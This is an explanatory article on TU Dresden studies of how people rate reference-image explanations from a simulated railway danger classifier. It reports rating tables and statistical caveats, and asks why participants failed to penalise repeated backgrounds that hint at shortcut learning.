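A timestamp or a band-aid fits inside a small crop, so ten such crops show a viewer little else. A property such as being dangerously close to a railway track can't be cropped this tightly, because it depends on the person, the rails and the gap between them. A reference image of it has to show much of the scene, including the person's clothes and whatever is behind them, and the classifier might be using any of these.

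Psychologists at TU Dresden have run two studies on how people judge reference sets made of scenes. Both belong to XRAISE, a project that investigates how explanations could improve safety evaluations of AI for trains (TU Dresden, *New project*, 2023). People in these studies liked reference images that closely resembled the picture being explained, and they did not rate the AI lower when the resemblance extended to an irrelevant background. This finding is fairly solid, but the reason for it is not well established.

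### Five kinds of reference set

In the first study, 33 people rated a simulated AI that sorted pictures of people near railway tracks into "dangerous" and "not dangerous". Its reference images were chosen by hand. In *The Trade-off Between Precision and Robustness in Explainable AI*, a conference talk about the study, Müller explains that it was motivated by a conflict between how such explanations are usually evaluated, which favours sets of closely matching images, and the need for a robust classifier to generalise. If the classifier has learned that being on the tracks is dangerous, its reference images should include people standing on the tracks as well as people walking on them.

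Each participant judged 60 pictures. They first said whether the AI's decision was correct. Then they saw the picture with a heatmap over the people in it, next to five smaller images of "what the AI has seen", and rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job.

| Reference set | What the five images show | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | same relation to the tracks, same action | 62.8 |
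| Generalised | same relation, usually with varied actions | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | same relation, one different action throughout | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | same action, varied relations | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | only a surface feature in common, such as red clothing | 31.9 |

All the differences were significant except the one between generalised and wrong-action sets. If the picture showed someone walking on the tracks, people gave about the same rating whether the reference images showed mixed activities or five people standing still. The first set suggests that the AI has learned the general idea of being on the tracks, and the second that it has mistaken walking for standing.

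Participants' agreement with the decision mattered more than the reference images did. Even irrelevant sets scored 44.3 when participants agreed that a scene was dangerous, while precise sets scored only 40.7 when they disagreed with a "dangerous" verdict. This is a bad sign for audits, because a classifier that relies on a spurious feature is usually right on images like those it was trained on.

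The low ratings for generalised sets don't prove that people dislike generalisation. A person's action can affect how much danger they are in, so a participant could reasonably want the AI to keep track of the action. A fairer test needed a feature unrelated to danger.

### Four features that repeat or vary

Müller and Klausing used the scene background. All their pictures came from a railway testing facility, where the backgrounds differed only superficially. Fifty-nine people from the university's participant pool completed 128 trials each. They again judged the decision first, then rated the AI with five reference images in view. They never saw a heatmap.

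The researchers controlled how many of the five reference images matched the classified picture in each of four features: the person's distance from the tracks (less or more than a metre), the direction they faced, their action, and the background. Each feature either matched in all five images or varied, matching in only two or three. Every combination occurred in eight trials.

A repeated background is a warning sign because a program would select reference images for activating the classifier in much the same way as the classified picture. If the classifier ignores backgrounds, a picture of someone in the same position will qualify whatever is behind them, so the set should contain a mixture of backgrounds. Five matching backgrounds therefore suggest that the classifier relies on the background and that pictures with other backgrounds were left out because they activated it differently,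 unless the background is so common in the dataset that five images could easily share it by chance.

Participants had some help in reaching this conclusion. In an instruction video, the researchers used the example of recognising a dog to explain that reference images could be too dissimilar or too similar, and that if they are too similar, it is unclear whether the AI would recognise other images. They did not mention backgrounds, the spurious feature in this case, but participants knew what kind of problem to expect.

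| Feature | Same in all five | Varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

The first three differences were highly significant, but the one for background was not (p = .100). Participants who applied the warning should have rated the AI lower when the background repeated, yet on average participants rated it very slightly higher.

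The published test statistic implies a 95% interval of about −0.3 to 3.1 points for the background difference, so the non-significant result doesn't show that people were indifferent. On average, they could have had no preference, or a preference for repeated backgrounds half as large as their preference for repeated actions. They are unlikely to have preferred varied backgrounds by more than about a third of a point. The study is therefore better evidence that people don't penalise a repeated background than that they don't care about it.

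### When people preferred the repeated background

The effect of the background depended on the other features. When all five images matched the classified picture in distance, a repeated background made no significant difference to the ratings (p = .899). When distance varied, people rated the AI higher if the background was the same (p = .010). In a finer breakdown, this preference appeared in two of the eight combinations of the other features, one where action and direction were the same but distance varied (p = .043) and one where only action was the same (p < .001).

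Müller and Klausing connect this to two ways a classifier can go wrong. An overfitted classifier uses irrelevant features as well as relevant ones, while a classifier that has learned a shortcut uses irrelevant features instead of relevant ones. In their data, people were indifferent to the pattern that suggests overfitting, where everything matches, including the background. They sometimes favored patterns that suggest a shortcut, where the background matches but the distance does not.

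The evidence about shortcuts is less clear than this summary implies. A shortcut would be most obvious in a set where distance, direction and action all vary and only the background repeats, but people showed no significant preference for the repeated background in such sets. This also counts against one of the researchers' suggestions, that people wanted at least something to match when the AI got the important features wrong. If that were true, the preference should have been strongest when nothing else matched. However, each comparison used only eight trials per person for each kind of background, so chance could have hidden a real preference.

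Chance could also have produced some of the preferences. The analysis tested 16 effects that involve the background. If none of them were real, slightly under one would still come out significant on average. The researchers report three significant effects, two of them with p-values between .03 and .05. They corrected their pairwise comparisons for multiple testing but don't say whether the correction covers all eight combinations. If it did, the result with p < .001 would remain significant but the one with p = .043 would not.

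An average near zero could also come from two groups with opposite preferences, so Müller and Klausing looked at individuals. For 40 of the 59 people, the average ratings for same and varied backgrounds differed by less than five points. Another 14 preferred the same background by at least five points, and 5 preferred varied ones by that much. Some of those 19 may have had no real preference. Suppose that each person's ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points for reasons unrelated to the background. The difference between two averages of 64 ratings then has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and 16% of indifferent people, or about 9 out of 59, would reach the five-point threshold by chance. They should be equally likely to do so in either direction. If the two preferences were equally common, a split as uneven as 14 to 5 would happen about 6% of the time, so the evidence that more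 people prefer the same background is suggestive at best. In any case, very few people consistently did what the instructions recommended.

### Rating the scene instead of the classifier

Müller and Klausing's main explanation is substitution, the habit of answering an easier question in place of a hard one. The hard question is what the classifier has learned, and the easier one is whether the images get the important things right. People who answer the easier question will care most about distance, because it affects danger the most, and ignore the background, because it doesn't matter. The four differences in the table fall in the order this explanation predicts.

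A study without any reference images provides independent support. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) reports three experiments with 33 people each. Participants watched image sequences in which a simulated AI highlighted the people it had detected near railway tracks. The instructions made clear that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not assess danger. In the first experiment, when the AI missed someone who was hard to see, it scored an average of 81.9 if that person was far away and out of the train's path, but 36.3 if the person was close and in the train's path.

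The gap remains when distance is held roughly constant, so it isn't only that participants might have been more forgiving when people were far away and harder to detect. Among hard-to-see people within 40 metres of the train, a miss scored 36.3 in the train's path and 68.6 outside it. For close people in plain sight, the figures were 44.9 and 63.7. Participants seem to have judged how well the AI would prevent collisions, although they knew this was not its task.

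Substitution explains why people would ignore the background, but not why they would prefer a repeated one. A second explanation is that people treat similarity as accuracy. If an AI is supposed to find similar pictures, people would rate the most similar ones highest and count a matching background as a small extra success. Participants' comments in the first railway study fit this explanation. Those who mentioned how closely the images matched the classified picture usually complained that the match was too loose, and nobody complained that it was too close. Those who mentioned variety within a set mostly thought there was too much. Müller similarly concludes in the talk that people may expect AI systems to be "maximally precise".

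Müller and Klausing found no significant correlation between the preference for a repeated background and any other preference. The only strong correlation, 0.61, was between the preferences for direction and action. This is some evidence against the idea that some people simply like similarity more than others, since those who favoured a repeated distance should then also have favoured a repeated background. However, individual background preferences were small and noisy, which would weaken any correlation with them.

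The two explanations are hard to separate with these data. Someone who rewards similarity but weights each feature by its importance for danger will give nearly the same ratings as someone who ignores the classifier and checks the important features, because both will give the background almost no weight.

Müller and Klausing offer a third possibility, which they call highly speculative. When people explain something, they often hold the unimportant details constant so that the important difference stands out. Participants may have read the reference images in the same way. As support, the researchers say that ratings differed more between same and varied directions when the background was consistent. A viewer with this habit would take a repeated background for clear presentation, when it actually reflects what the classifier has learned.

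### How far the result reaches

Participants rated how well the AI had done its job but were not asked what it had used to decide. Someone could notice the repeated background, conclude that the classifier relied on it, and still give a good rating because the decision was correct. This is quite plausible, since agreement with the decision outweighed even the worst reference images in the first study. Asking participants whether they would approve the classifier for use on another railway might have revealed doubts that the rating did not.

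The simulation also made the signal less consistent than it would be in a real audit. Participants were told they were evaluating an AI that classified danger, and its reference images repeated the background in half of the trials, in random order. If a real classifier relied on backgrounds, its reference images would presumably repeat them much more regularly, and an auditor might notice the pattern after twenty or thirty cases. Even the varied sets matched the classified picture's background in two or three of the five images, so the two conditions differed less than full reliance on backgrounds would differ from none.

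In other respects, the task was easier than an audit. The researchers point out that the background was repeated exactly, which is easy to see. A real classifier might instead depend on sunny weather or a rural setting, and the five images would then show five different places. People did not object even to the exact repetition, which is worrying because a subtler pattern should be harder to notice.

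The form of the explanation may matter even more. Each set of five images explained the decision as a whole, so it mixed everything the AI was supposed to have used. In the border experiment, where reference images helped, participants saw a separate set for each of four channels. If a danger classifier had one channel for people close to rails and another for a particular embankment, the second channel's reference images might show the embankment with and without people, which would make the background stand out. We can't tell from the railway studies how people would judge such a display, and a relation like distance from the tracks would still be difficult to isolate.

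The two studies also cannot show whether reference images reveal this fault better or worse than heatmaps do. Everyone in the first study saw a heatmap beside the reference images, and everyone in the second saw reference images without one. A background occupies its own part of the picture, so an accurate heatmap could have marked it directly. People who saw only that heatmap might have done better than Müller and Klausing's participants, or they might not have objected to the background either.

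The participants in both studies were novices, and experts might well respond differently. In *Beyond object identification*, Müller and Schmidt (2024) interviewed 33 train drivers about pictures with potential obstacles. The drivers reasoned about what people were doing and might be thinking, which novices rarely did. But knowing the railway might not make someone more suspicious of a repeated background. In real traffic, surroundings such as a platform are useful evidence about danger, so a driver might think it sensible for a classifier to use the background. An engineer who has dealt with overfitted models is perhaps more likely to object, but neither study tested engineers.

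### Which step failed

To detect the fault, a participant had to notice that the backgrounds were the same, infer that the classifier used the background, and judge that it should not. The ratings in Müller and Klausing's study depend on all three steps, so for the 40 people whose ratings hardly changed, there is no way to tell which step failed, or whether they completed all three but did not let their conclusion affect their ratings.

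The cases in which people preferred a repeated background are a little more informative. If the preference is real, at least some participants must have registered the repetition, even if they could not have described it. Either they failed to connect it with what the classifier used, or they made the connection and approved. The substitution explanation implies that they failed to make the connection, because people who are judging the scene never ask what the classifier relies on. The explanation that people treat similarity as accuracy is compatible with either possibility.

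The first study has more direct evidence about noticing, because participants also wrote a short label for what the AI had seen. The table shows how often these labels mentioned each kind of information, excluding two participants who labelled the classified picture by mistake.

| Reference set | Relation to tracks | Action | Surface feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 94% | 56% | 0% |
| Generalised | 94% | 37% | 0% |
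| Wrong action | 96% | 35% | 1% |
| Wrong relation | 87% | 37% | 0% |
| Irrelevant | 12% | 31% | 42% |

In the wrong-action sets, all five people were doing the same thing, yet only 35% of labels mentioned an action, about as many as when the actions were mixed. In the wrong-relation sets, the images shared an action but varied in the relation to the tracks. Participants mentioned the relation in 87% of labels and the action in 37%. They seem to have described what they thought was important on a railway, whether or not the images had it in common.

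The irrelevant sets come closest to a spurious feature, since the five images shared nothing systematic except a surface feature such as red clothing. Fewer than half of the labels mentioned any surface feature, and some participants just wrote "person" or "man". These sets received the lowest ratings of all, but that doesn't show that participants noticed the shared feature, because they could give a low rating just because the images lacked anything relevant to danger. Participants mentioned that the tracks were missing in 2.4% of all the explanations for their ratings.

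These labels suggest that the first step fails quite often, before anyone reasons about the classifier. But they don't show what happened with the backgrounds. Participants had to keep their labels to a word or a short phrase, so someone could have noticed the red clothing but not thought it worth including. A background that repeats exactly across five whole scenes may also be much easier to notice than a red jacket. Müller and Klausing also did not ask participants to write any labels.
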